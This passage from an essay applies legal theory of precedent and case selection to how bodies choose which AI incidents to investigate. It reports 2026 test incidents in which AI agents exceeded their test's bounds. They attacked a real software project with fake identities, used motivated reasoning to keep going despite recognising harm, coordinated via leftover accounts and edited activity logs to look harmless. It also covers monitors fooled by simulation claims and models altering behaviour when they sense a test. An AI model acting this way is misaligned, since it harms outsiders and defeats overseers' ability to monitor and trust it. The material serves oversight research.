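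Carnehl and Schneider value a discovery by how much it reduces uncertainty about other questions, whatever the answer is. In a gap of intermediate length, their researcher chooses the midpoint, which would be case 5 in the example. Callander and Clark's court moves away from the midpoint because it cares only about uncertainty that could change a judgment. The better model for an investigator depends on how people will use its report. If developers must decide whether to release a product, the investigator should favor incidents near the doubtful boundary. If they are deciding how much monitoring to buy, any gain in precision helps, and the most novel incident becomes more attractive.

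Carnehl and Schneider also consider "moonshots", which are questions so far from existing knowledge that answering them brings little immediate benefit. The answers can still guide later researchers working on the questions in between, and Carnehl and Schneider find that this makes a moonshot worthwhile if the funder is patient and the cost of research is neither very low nor very high. Callander and Clark's court considers only the present period, so their model probably undervalues novel cases for a body that expects to carry out a series of related investigations.

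### Published investigations as precedents

Developers could use published investigations much as lower courts use precedents. Suppose AI agents are ranked on a scale by how much freedom they have. An agent at 0 can only read the files in one folder, while an agent at 10 has stored passwords, open internet access and hours to work without approval. Investigators measure the margin by which a common monitoring tool keeps an agent under control, and a negative margin means the tool is not enough. They have published reports on an agent at 0, where the tool worked easily (+9), and an agent at 10, where it narrowly failed (−1). Other developers might assume that the margin falls steadily between the two and infer that they can rely on the tool for agents up to 9.

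A severity trigger would probably select another incident near 10 for the next investigation, because agents with the most freedom can do the most damage. In the model, that is one of the least useful places to look, since developers already know roughly what happens there. They would learn more about where the tool stops working from a near miss at 7.5.

Nobody has measured how much developers rely on published investigations in this way, but there are signs that one incident can affect decisions about others. After the Hugging Face breach, developers soon identified similar undisclosed incidents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) changed its evaluation protocols after OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during its tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). AISI,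 however, was learning from its own incident.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the Institute had deliberately tested the models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. That test would lie near 10 on the imaginary line. An oversight body would probably learn less about ordinary use from a second incident under equally permissive conditions than from one in which some of those filters were on.

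A court in the model can hear any case on the line, but an investigator can choose only among incidents it knows about, and there may be none at 7.5. A body that can run the AI models itself could fill that gap by giving an agent that much freedom and testing whether the tool still controls it.

The pool of incidents also consists mostly of failures. In the model, the higher court does not know whether a case's outcome is above or below zero until it hears the case. But when an agent has escaped and done damage, everyone already knows that the safeguards failed on that occasion, though not by how much or why. A near miss is more like the model's unheard case if nobody can say whether a safeguard or luck prevented the harm.

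Finally, the model requires incidents to fit on a single line. Real incidents differ in the AI model involved, the tools it could use, its task and the people supervising it. When cases differ in many ways at once, a new one is less likely to lie between two that investigators have already explained. More of the pool then resembles cases beyond the last precedent, where analogy is least reliable.

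### Developers with different aims

Callander and Clark assume that all courts want the same judgments, but developers and investigators may want different ones. A developer bears the whole cost of an extra safeguard but often only part of the harm it would prevent, so the developer may tolerate more risk than the investigator would.

Suppose a developer adds a second safeguard only if it expects a margin below −2. The line between the two published cases never falls below −1, so the developer adds none. An investigation at 7.5 would change its behaviour only if the margin there were below −2, and the chance of that is about 10%. For a developer that shared the investigator's threshold of zero, almost any finding would shift the point at which it added a safeguard.

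How much an incident teaches therefore depends on who will act on the report. A body whose main audience is reluctant developers might do better to choose an incident that could reveal a large failure, even if a careful engineer would learn more from another. It could also direct its findings to a regulator that can impose the safeguard.

Callander and Clark mention that a higher court that disagrees with lower courts might also leave them some discretion in applying its rules, announce a rule other than the one it prefers, or deliberately make its doctrine unclear. An investigating body should not copy the last two. Its recommendations seldom bind anyone, so it depends on readers believing that its reports give its honest view.

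### Investigations that do not find the answer

The higher court in the model always discovers the true outcome, but AI investigators often cannot. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the causes of incidents involving agents into three categories. System factors come from training and design, contextual factors from the agent's task, tools and information, and cognitive errors from how the agent understood the situation and decided what to do. One incident can involve all three. For example, an agent might send private data to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions, the developer had not filtered such text, and the agent mistook the instructions for its user's.

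An investigator needs activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the tools the agent used to test such explanations. Public databases usually lack the most useful records, such as the agent's chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before acting). Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

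Even a developer with full access may not find a clear cause. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause the problem. AISI should have had unusually good evidence about its July incident, because it had run the test in which the incident occurred. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and nearly three months later, on 23 October, AISI published its examination of why one of the models had attacked a software project.

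If the evidence for case 7.5 in the earlier example is weak, investigating it might produce an estimate whose error has a variance of 7.5, the same as the outcome's. Developers should then give the estimate only half weight, and the total gain falls from 2.5 to about 1.2. The gain would be larger from investigating case 5 or case 9 with complete evidence, at 1.5 and 1.9 respectively. A body should therefore check which logs and model versions still exist before it chooses an incident to investigate.

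### Models that change every few months

The path in Callander and Clark's model is fixed, so a precedent stays valid forever. Each new precedent in an area of law leaves less to learn, and the court eventually stops hearing cases there because the benefit of another hearing is smaller than its cost.

Callander and Clark recognise that new facts can reopen an old question. A colonial ordinance of 1647 allowed private ownership of beaches in what is now Maine, and courts more or less settled the matter in the nineteenth century. Litigation returned in the 1980s, and they suggest this was because the public had begun to use beaches for leisure, which earlier courts had never had to consider.

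AI developers replace their models within months. A new model may behave differently in the same situation, so investigators can no longer be sure how a case they have already explained would turn out. How soon this happens probably depends on the cause of the incident. A flaw in a widely used tool can outlast several models, while a behavior that one model learned in training may disappear with the next release.

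The investigator does not know the cause when it chooses an incident, but it may be able to check quickly whether the latest models still fail at the same task. A fault that appears in several models from different developers is more likely to still matter when the report comes out. If only a retired model fails, there is less to learn from an investigation, although it may still show how the developer's testing missed the problem.

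### When a court should wait

A court also has to decide when to take up a question. American judges use the word "percolation" for letting several lower courts rule on a new issue before the Supreme Court settles it. The Supreme Court can then draw on more arguments and experience.

Clark and Kastellec, in *The Supreme Court and Percolation in the Lower Courts*, treat this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which gathering information has drawbacks and someone has to decide when to stop and act. In their model, a legal question has two possible answers, A and B, and the Supreme Court does not know which it would prefer if it were fully informed. Lower courts rule on the question independently, one at a time. In the basic model, each is more likely to be right than wrong.

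After each lower-court ruling, the Supreme Court can settle the question or wait for another ruling. Settling it wrongly causes a loss of *L*. Each round of waiting causes a loss of *k*, because there is still no national rule, plus a further *c* if lower courts have already disagreed.

The Court updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Suppose it thinks that A is right with probability *v*, and lower courts make mistakes with probability λ in either direction. After another ruling for A, its belief becomes

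v(1 − λ) ÷ [v(1 − λ) + (1 − v)λ]

Suppose λ is 30%, *L* is 100, and the Court begins with no view either way. If the first court chooses A and the second chooses B, the Court is again 50% confident in each answer. Settling the question now would bring an expected loss of 50. One more ruling would raise the Court's confidence in one of the answers to 70% and reduce the expected loss to 30, so it should wait if another round of waiting adds a loss of less than 20.

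Now suppose that four courts choose A before a fifth chooses B. The Court is about 93% confident in A. Another ruling for B would lower this to about 84%, but the Court would still choose A, so it has little reason to wait for that ruling. The Court therefore has reason to wait when lower courts disagree early, but to act when they disagree late.

Clark and Kastellec compared this prediction with 336 conflicts that the Supreme Court resolved between 1985 and 1995. The Court stepped in immediately 46% of the time when the conflict arose with the second lower-court ruling, and 71% of the time when it arose with the seventh. The pattern fits the model, but the data include only conflicts that the Court eventually resolved, so they cannot show how a new conflict affects the chance that the Court will ever hear the issue.

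The model also predicts that waiting is most useful when lower courts are moderately reliable. One ruling is enough if they are nearly always right, and more rulings add almost nothing if they are little better than chance.

In an extended version, lower courts lean towards one answer, and a ruling against a court's own leaning is more informative. A similar inference seems reasonable for AI incidents. A developer's finding that its own model was at fault should count for more than a finding that a user misused it, because the developer would normally prefer to blame the user.

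### When waiting is wrong for AI incidents

The case for percolation is disputed even for courts. Coenen and Davis conclude in *Percolation's Value* (2021) that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks only in limited circumstances. Much of the information the Supreme Court gets from lower-court opinions would reach it anyway through briefs and academic commentary. While the Court waits, people in different parts of the country live under different rules, and some lose cases they would have won after a Supreme Court ruling. In a 1983 death penalty case, Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that prisoners might be executed before the Court decided whether the state had violated their rights.

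An investigator who waits may learn even less than a higher court that waits. Lower courts have to decide the cases before them, and they publish many of their reasons. A developer that suffers a similar incident may repair the fault privately and publish nothing. If so, after six months the investigator has more incidents to choose from, but outsiders understand them no better.

The explanations that do appear may not be independent. Clark and Kastellec assume that each lower court reaches its own view, and warn that the Supreme Court learns less if courts copy one another. Developers use many of the same tools and read one another's reports. If one company blames a fault in a shared tool and five others repeat the diagnosis without checking it, the investigator has only one piece of evidence.

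Waiting also gives a developer time to delete logs or retire the model, whereas a court's record of a case survives and the same legal question is likely to come up again in another case. The best incident to investigate in July could therefore be a poor choice by December, as in the example where weak evidence halved the gain.

Harm may also continue while the body waits. In Clark and Kastellec's terms, *k* is high when a fault is still active in products that many people use. If a monitoring tool that a dozen developers rely on has an unexplained flaw, an agent could escape at any of them during each month of waiting. The benefit of seeing a second or third incident would have to be large to justify that risk.

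It can still make sense to wait. If a developer has withdrawn the faulty system and handed over its logs and a copy of the model, delay does little harm. If two other developers then start their own inquiries into similar failures, their findings might show whether all three had a common cause. The investigating body could then choose the most informative of the three incidents instead of the first one it heard about.

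An oversight body should probably secure evidence before choosing which incident to investigate. Requesting that a developer preserve logs and model versions takes far less work than an investigation, so the body could do this for every incident it might want to investigate. The body would need either the legal power to require preservation or the developer's agreement, and many bodies lack that power.

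Coenen and Davis propose two changes for the Supreme Court that would also suit an investigator. They think that when the Court declines a case to let the issue percolate in the lower courts, it should state what information it hopes to gain and later explain whether the delay helped. They also suggest that the Court could take a case and ask lower courts for their views while it is pending. An investigating body could likewise open an inquiry at once and ask every developer that uses the faulty tool whether it has seen the same problem.

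## When findings hold beyond the case

An investigation establishes facts about only one incident, however well the oversight body chose it. Whether a finding generalises to cases that nobody investigated depends on whether the same cause operates elsewhere, whether the same remedy would work there, and whether a rule written with one incident in mind suits different incidents.

The cause found in one incident may also exist in other systems where the recommended remedy wouldn't work. Suppose an agent deletes a clinic's records because it misreads a date, and the investigators recommend that a person approve every deletion. Many other agents may misread dates, but the remedy may fail at a firm where staff approve hundreds of requests a day without reading them. It also makes no sense for an agent whose only job is to delete temporary files.

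Legal scholars have written mostly about rules, because a court that settles a dispute between two parties also makes law for everyone. The AI evidence from 2026 is more about causes and remedies.

### Why one case can be a poor basis for a rule

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that judges are badly placed to make rules because they make them while deciding a case. The argument has five steps:

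1. A court that decides a case also makes a rule for later cases.
2. To make a good rule, the court needs a fair idea of all the cases the rule will cover.
3. The case in front of the judge is vivid and detailed, while the others are abstract.
4. People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, so the judge takes the vivid case as more typical than it is.
5. The resulting rule fits that case better than it fits the many untypical ones it also governs.

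The fourth step is what psychologists call the availability heuristic. In a well-known experiment, most people thought that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter, because words that begin with K are easier to recall. The claim that judges make the same mistake when they write rules is an inference from such experiments.

One good reply is that judges also hear about people outside the case, since lawyers spend much of their time warning how a proposed rule would affect them. Another is that a court can correct a poor rule when later cases expose its flaws. But those later cases reach the court through the same filters as the earlier ones, and people who obey a bad rule without challenging it give the court no occasion to change it.

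Schauer's argument also needs a comparison with another way of making rules. Jeffrey Rachlinski's *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006) compares courts with legislatures. Both have psychological strengths and weaknesses. A legislature can gather statistics and hear from people in many situations before it writes a rule. But legislators react to notorious events too, and from a distance they may not see how a rule will affect a particular person. Courts see those effects closely, and different judges consider the same issue in different forms over the years.

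An investigating body studies one incident in detail, as a court does, but it could also test a draft recommendation on a dozen dissimilar incidents from its pool before publishing it. That would take a few days and directly address Schauer's fourth step.

### Great cases and hard cases

The older saying that hard cases make bad law is narrower than Schauer's argument. It usually refers to cases in which a sound law would cause someone special hardship, and the court bends the law to avoid it. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes extended the saying in 1904, when the Supreme Court broke up a railway merger that had created the world's largest company. "Great cases, like hard cases, make bad law," he wrote in dissent. He thought people called such cases great because they aroused intense interest at the time, not because they mattered much to future law.

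Shahshahani (2021), in *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?*, models the saying mathematically and separates three meanings of "hard". A case may be hard because it has striking facts that legal doctrine cannot take into account (special hardship), because a lot depends on who wins (importance), or because its facts lie near the border of what the law allows (closeness). The model assumes a well-meaning court that knows the ideal rule but also cares about the parties in front of it.

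An invented example illustrates the main results. The best deadline for an injury claim is 30 days, and one claimant files on day 32 after a month in a coma. The law cannot make an exception for comas, so the court must either refuse the claim or extend the deadline for everyone. Refusing this claim does 10 units of harm, and each day added to the deadline does 1 unit of harm in later cases.

Extending the deadline to day 32 does 2 units of harm, so the court extends it. If the claimant had filed on day 50, the extension would do 20 units of harm and the court would refuse. But if a whole town's livelihood depended on the claim, refusal would do 25 units of harm, and the court would extend the deadline even to day 50. Without the coma, it would have no reason to move the deadline in any of these cases.

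In the model, too, a case's importance and closeness affect the quality of the law only when there is special hardship. Important cases and close cases are then more likely to distort the rule, but the distortion from a close case does less damage because the court has to move the rule only a little.

Shahshahani illustrates the pressure with a 2014 copyright case. An actor received death threats after a film-maker dubbed insults to the prophet Muhammad over her lines. A panel of federal judges stretched copyright law to let her have the film's trailer taken down, although she had contributed very little to the film. A larger panel of the same court later reversed the decision.

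A body that investigates AI incidents has less reason than a court to distort a rule, because it doesn't usually decide who wins a case. But it may have a reason if it also wants redress for the people harmed. It might call a reasonable precaution negligent so that a bereaved family can win compensation, and other developers would then treat that finding as the standard. Shahshahani notes that courts can protect good law by using equity, a set of powers to relieve hardship in a single case without changing the general rule. An investigative body could similarly recommend help for the family in one part of its report and precautions for the industry in another.

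### When a partisan helps to choose

Some lawyers take cases mainly to change the law, and they look for clients whose facts will push a court in the direction they want. Shahshahani finds that these lawyers improve the law compared with a random choice of cases. This holds even if the rule they want is as far as possible from the ideal one, provided they have only modest power over which cases go to court.

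This happens because partisans reject the cases that would make the worst law by their own standards, and many of those cases would also make bad law by everyone else's.

Suppose an investigating body has a shortlist of five incidents, and the peculiar facts of each could lead it to recommend safeguards that are too lax or too strict. On a scale where 0 is ideal, negative numbers are too lax and positive numbers are too strict, the five recommendations would be at −8, −4, 0, +4 and +8. If the body chooses an incident at random, the average error is 4.8. If an industry group that wants the laxest possible rules can strike out one incident, it removes the one at +8, and the average error of a random choice from the rest falls to 4. A second strike leaves the average at 4, and a third raises it to 6. After a fourth, only the incident at −8 remains, so the group gets the rule it wanted and the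 error is 8.

In Shahshahani's model, whether more power does harm depends on how close a partisan's preferred rule is to the ideal. If it is close enough, extra power always improves the law. If the partisan's aims are only moderately good, extra power eventually starts to make the law worse, but society is still better off than it would be without the partisan. A very powerful partisan with extreme aims leaves society worse off than if there were no partisan.

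The model is a theory of courts, and nobody has tested it on investigations. The shortlist example also works only because some recommendations are too strict and others too lax. If all five had been ideal or too lax, the industry group's first strike would have removed the ideal one. A strike might also remove the incident with the highest learning value. An oversight body that gave industry or consumer groups one strike each would have to publish what they struck.

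It matters who decides the facts, as well as who chooses the cases. In another version of Shahshahani's model, trial courts have some freedom in deciding what happened, and a higher court largely has to accept their account. Cases without any special hardship can then produce bad law too, and cases of moderate difficulty are the most likely to do so. AI investigators often depend on a developer's account of events, much as the higher court depends on the trial court's.

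### Narrow and broad recommendations

Even when a case is typical and its facts are reported honestly, whoever writes a rule from it has to decide how widely the rule should apply. *Scope and precedent* (Clark, 2015) models this as a trade-off. A rule tied closely to the facts of one case gives clear instructions for cases just like it, but its authority weakens quickly as the facts change. A rule based on a general principle covers more cases but is vaguer in all of them, including those almost identical to the first.

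Clark's examples are two Supreme Court decisions from 2011 on when people may sue as a group. In one, the Court decided only whether investors had to show, before suing as a group, that a company's deception had caused their losses. In the other, it held that women employed by Wal-Mart did not have enough in common to sue together. That principle could apply to almost any group, but lower courts have to work out for themselves what "enough in common" means.

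In Clark's model, whether a narrow or a broad recommendation is better depends partly on how representative the case is. As an invented example, suppose a narrow recommendation gives developers the right answer in 95% of incidents like the one investigated and 50% of others, while a broad one does so in 80% and 70%.

| Share of the pool that resembles the case | Narrow recommendation right | Broad recommendation right |
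|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 78% |
| 20% | 59% | 72% |

On these figures, a precise recommendation works better after a typical incident, and a broad principle works better after an unusual one. But this assumes that investigators can draw a sound principle from an unusual incident, which Schauer doubts. If the principle were right in only 50% of the dissimilar cases, the broad recommendation would be worse in both rows. After investigating an unusual incident, a body may therefore do best to publish a narrow recommendation and wait for a second case before announcing a principle.

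### The July test

The fullest evidence on whether AI findings generalise comes from the July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

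In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, so this was a near miss.

AISI's August report listed several factors that contributed to the agents' behavior. The agents had open internet access, nobody was monitoring their actions in real time, and their instructions did not rule out deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. That mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs with complete instructions.

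In October, AISI's researchers published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of why the model had attacked a real person while describing that person as part of the simulation. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so software regularly replaces the record with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the model submitted its code, then let the model carry on. Another AI system imitated the internet, so nothing reached the real one.

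The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, each suggesting or stating either that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise or that the internet was real. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Separately, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the exercise.

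With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was not allowed. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 30%.

### Which explanations survived

Correcting the mistake about who was real did not stop the attack, which suggests that an honest mistake, the simplest explanation, was not the cause.

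Another possibility was that the model was not capable enough to weigh the evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was fictional. The most common was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use one. Mythos 5 gave more of these bad reasons than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so lack of ability does not explain them. All the bad reasons also supported the conclusion that let the model continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

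The researchers also suggest that Anthropic's training taught the model to answer questions about harm correctly without teaching it to act on those answers during a long, difficult task. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers could not test it without detailed information about the training.

Anthropic had reached similar conclusions about different incidents in an assessment published in September, which covered four cases in which its models had broken into outsiders' systems during hacking exercises. In July, it had described the first three as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it decided it had relied too much on those statements. It now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty test set-up.

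In the four earlier incidents, Anthropic had found no attempt by its models to coordinate with other agents or to hide what they had done. Those findings did not hold for the AISI incident, in which Mythos 5's actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) deals with that incident separately. During the AISI exercise, one agent left messages offering to work with others, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. An agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless after somebody questioned it.

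### The same conduct with different remedies

Two of Anthropic's incidents look alike from outside but called for different remedies. Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Stronger hints that they were real made little difference, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted by the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A developer who read only about Opus 4.7 might conclude that clearer signs about permission would solve the problem.

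Monitoring worked better on some incidents than on others. Anthropic tried several kinds of monitor on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

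Järviniemi and colleagues tested how widespread the behaviour was by putting eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and measuring how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also looked at why models stopped in the exercises where they did not try this.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
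| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Forbidden or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The behaviour is clearly not limited to one model or company. The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it could not see how to succeed, so it might attack where a way to succeed was easier to see. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

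### Why newer models did better

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. If better training is the reason, other developers could copy it. Anthropic has some evidence for this. Adding more exercises in good conduct to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test the training had not covered. The company also looked for the origin of the problem and found no single root cause.

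The newer models may instead have behaved well because they recognised a test. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 considered that its conduct might be under test in only 2% of runs, while the later Anthropic models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues are therefore not confident that training caused the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

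Evaluation awareness is a growing problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects Anthropic's own figures on how often a model treated a situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. This happened in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The post criticises Anthropic for not saying in which direction the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Nobody can correct a test result for evaluation awareness without that information.

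### What replay can and cannot show

Investigators can come close to returning an AI model to the moment of an incident with no memory of what followed. They can change one fact and run the scenario 25 times, or put a different model in the same position. After a plane crash, investigators can put other pilots in a simulator, but they cannot erase the original pilot's memory of what happened.

Replay can also show whether an outcome was typical. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased research model realised that its target was real and broke off the attack. When Anthropic reran the episode, the model kept attacking in most runs, so the company thinks the original outcome may have been luck. Someone who read only the original log would have credited the model with good sense.

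AISI's researchers never reran the original scene exactly. The model's own summary had called real people "personas", and the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones before every experiment. That change should have made an attack less likely, so it strengthens their main finding.

A model may also detect that the scenario is artificial. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of the 100-exercise runs that the results it received were fabricated, so its rate on the real internet may differ from the 32% in the table. The researchers left the model out of their main analysis of the July incident for the same reason.

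Much of the evidence also comes from the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions, and nobody can fully check either against what goes on inside the model. The wording of a question can greatly affect the findings. When the researchers asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of seven models said yes, yet often attacked. The contradiction was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

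Results can also change from one replay to another. In Anthropic's recreation of its Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs. In AISI's 100 exercises, the same two models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. These figures do not conflict, because the scenarios and definitions of harm were different, but a regulator who had seen only one could badly misjudge how dangerous the models are in other settings. All of these experiments involved hacking exercises, so they reveal little about how the models behave when they book travel or keep accounts.

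### Which causes are likely to recur

The three kinds of cause that Ezell and colleagues distinguish help to predict what one developer can learn from another's incident.

Contextual factors, such as the task and the tools, are the easiest to check. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the same outside partner had built the exercise, and a configuration mistake had left internet access open. Any other customer of that partner could quickly check for the same mistake without knowing about Anthropic's models. In the AISI incident, staff had allowed internet access on purpose. AISI says this was common practice in such tests, so other organisations probably had the same weakness even if they shared no supplier with AISI.

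Biased reading of evidence, a cognitive error, appears in models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, but at very different rates. An investigator can reasonably warn all developers to test for it, but should not assume that another company's model makes the error as often as Mythos 5 does or that the same correction would work.

System factors, which come from design and training, are the hardest to judge. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. If so, the cause could be present at every company that trains models to complete long tasks. But similar conduct can have different causes, and the researchers had no access to the training. Anthropic, which did have access, found examples of biased reasoning in its training runs, but they did not become more frequent as training went on. This counts against the simplest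 version of the theory.

When an incident's cause lies in its context, an oversight body can make a precise recommendation immediately, but it needs evidence from several developers to support a claim about training. AISI's lessons include both narrow and broad rules. It now requires staff to justify giving an agent internet access in a test. This rule suits test laboratories but would be useless for an assistant that customers use to search the web. AISI also advises evaluators to assume that a capable agent may exceed its instructions, and to limit in advance what it could do. That principle would suit a web assistant too, but it leaves the developer to decide the limits.

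## What a choice to investigate signals

An investigating body starts to influence developers before it publishes any recommendation, because they can see which incidents it takes up. Signalling occurs when others draw conclusions from a body's choice to take or refuse a case, or from a developer's choice to disclose one. If the body declines an incident, the developer may conclude that its safeguards were good enough, or that nobody will look closely at the next incident of that kind. The body also has to decide how far to believe a developer that reports on itself.

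### What a refusal means

When the US Supreme Court declines to review a case, it is not endorsing the lower court's ruling, and it deliberately leaves many mistakes uncorrected. *Strategic Behavior at the Certiorari Stage of the Supreme Court* (2017) cites Chief Justice William Rehnquist's explanation that the Court had given up correcting errors in favour of deciding broader legal questions. A petitioner therefore has to show more than a judge's mistake.

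People still often read a denial as approval, because it has the same practical result for the losing side as another defeat and the Court seldom explains its reasons. This reading has some basis, since the justices overturn most of the rulings they review. They presumably look for rulings they dislike, so a denial is some evidence that they did not dislike the ruling.

The U.S. Supreme Court's denial of a petition is very weak evidence that the ruling was right, because the Court takes so few cases. In the October 2024 term it granted 68 of 4,021 petitions. If a fifth of the rulings in those petitions were wrong, and the Court took only wrong ones, 736 of the 3,953 rulings it left alone would still be wrong. A denial would therefore lower the chance of error only from 20% to about 19%.

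A refusal to investigate an AI incident could mean more. Suppose an oversight body hears of 40 serious incidents in a year, 10 of which involve a major failure of the developer's safeguards, and investigates 8. If it can spot the major failures in advance and takes only those, 2 of the 32 incidents it refuses will involve one, so a refusal lowers the chance of a major failure from 25% to about 6%. If it cannot tell the incidents apart, about 8 of the 32 will involve a major failure, so the chance stays at 25% and outsiders learn nothing from a refusal. Outsiders can count the refusals, but they rarely know how well the body can judge an incident from its first report.

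A developer would prefer to interpret a refusal to investigate as a sign that its safeguards are sound, and might present it that way to customers or in court. A body that publishes short reasons for its refusals should therefore make clear what kind of reason it had for each. It may have had no staff free, the logs may no longer exist, or the cause may already be known. None of these reasons should reassure anyone about the developer's safeguards. A refusal could do that only if it followed a preliminary inquiry into them.

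### How a court decides whom to check

A higher court that can review only a few rulings must decide which lower courts to trust. *Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy* (Cameron, Segal and Songer, 2000) models this as a game between one higher court and one lower court, again using police searches.

Anyone can see some of the facts that determine how intrusive a search was, such as whether the police searched a home and whether they had a warrant. Other facts, such as whether the police had good enough grounds for suspicion, become clear only from a close reading of the evidence. The lower court knows all of these facts, but the higher court knows only the visible ones and the lower court's decision unless it hears the case.

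Each court has a limit on how intrusive a search can be, and wants to exclude evidence from any search that exceeds it. In the paper's example, the lower court is more liberal and has its limit at 0, while the higher court has its limit at 1. They agree about searches below 0 and above 1, but between those limits the lower court wants to exclude evidence that the higher court would admit.

If this liberal court admits the evidence, the higher court can safely let the decision stand, because it would have admitted any evidence that a more liberal court admits. Cameron and colleagues compare this to President Nixon's visit to China. Nixon was a fierce opponent of communism, so when he decided to deal with Beijing, Americans could believe that it was time to do so.

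If the lower court excludes the evidence, the higher court can't be sure why. The search may have been outrageous, or it may lie in the disputed zone. Suppose the visible facts put it at 0.3 and the hidden facts could move it either way by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1. The search then has a 38% chance of lying in the disputed zone and a 24% chance of lying above 1. If the lower court excluded the evidence in every disputed case, 61% of its exclusions would be wrong by the higher court's standard.

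Either court loses 1 point for a wrong result, and the higher court loses half a point for holding a hearing. The higher court will therefore hear a case if it thinks the exclusion is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If the likelihood were 61%, it would hear every case. But if the lower court were certain of being reversed, it would stop excluding evidence in disputed cases, and hearings would then be pointless.

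The game settles where neither court can do better by changing its behaviour. The lower court excludes the evidence in 64% of disputed cases, which makes exactly half its exclusions wrong. The higher court hears two thirds of the exclusions. That rate depends on how much the lower court dislikes reversal:

chance of a hearing = 1 ÷ (1 + extra cost of being reversed)

The example sets the lower court's extra loss from being reversed at half a point, which gives 1 ÷ 1.5, or 67%. Real higher courts cannot dismiss judges or cut their pay, so this extra loss is mostly professional embarrassment. The less a lower court minds being reversed, the more often the higher court has to check it.

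When a search rates above about 0.69 on the visible facts, an exclusion is so likely to be right that a hearing is not worth holding. The lower court can then exclude any evidence it likes, even from disputed searches. Developers could exploit an investigating body in the same way if they knew it never investigated a certain kind of incident.

### What the search cases show

To test the model, Cameron and colleagues drew a random sample of more than 1,100 published appeals court decisions on searches from 1961 to 1990. The Supreme Court had reviewed only 18 of them, so the researchers added all the other search cases from the appeals courts that the Court had reviewed, and gave those cases less weight to correct for the oversampling.

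The analysis used 273 cases in which the losing side sought review between January 1972 and September 1986. The Court was stable and conservative on criminal justice in those years, and most appeals panels were more liberal. The researchers scored how intrusive each search looked from its visible facts. They used details such as region, religion and appointing president to estimate the leaning of the judge who wrote the opinion.

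| Appeals court's decision | Estimated chance of review |
|---|---|
| Admitted the evidence | Almost zero, rising to about 15% for the most intrusive searches |
| Excluded it, liberal judge | About 50%, however intrusive the search looked |
| Excluded it, more conservative judge | About 50% for less intrusive searches, about 18% for more intrusive ones |

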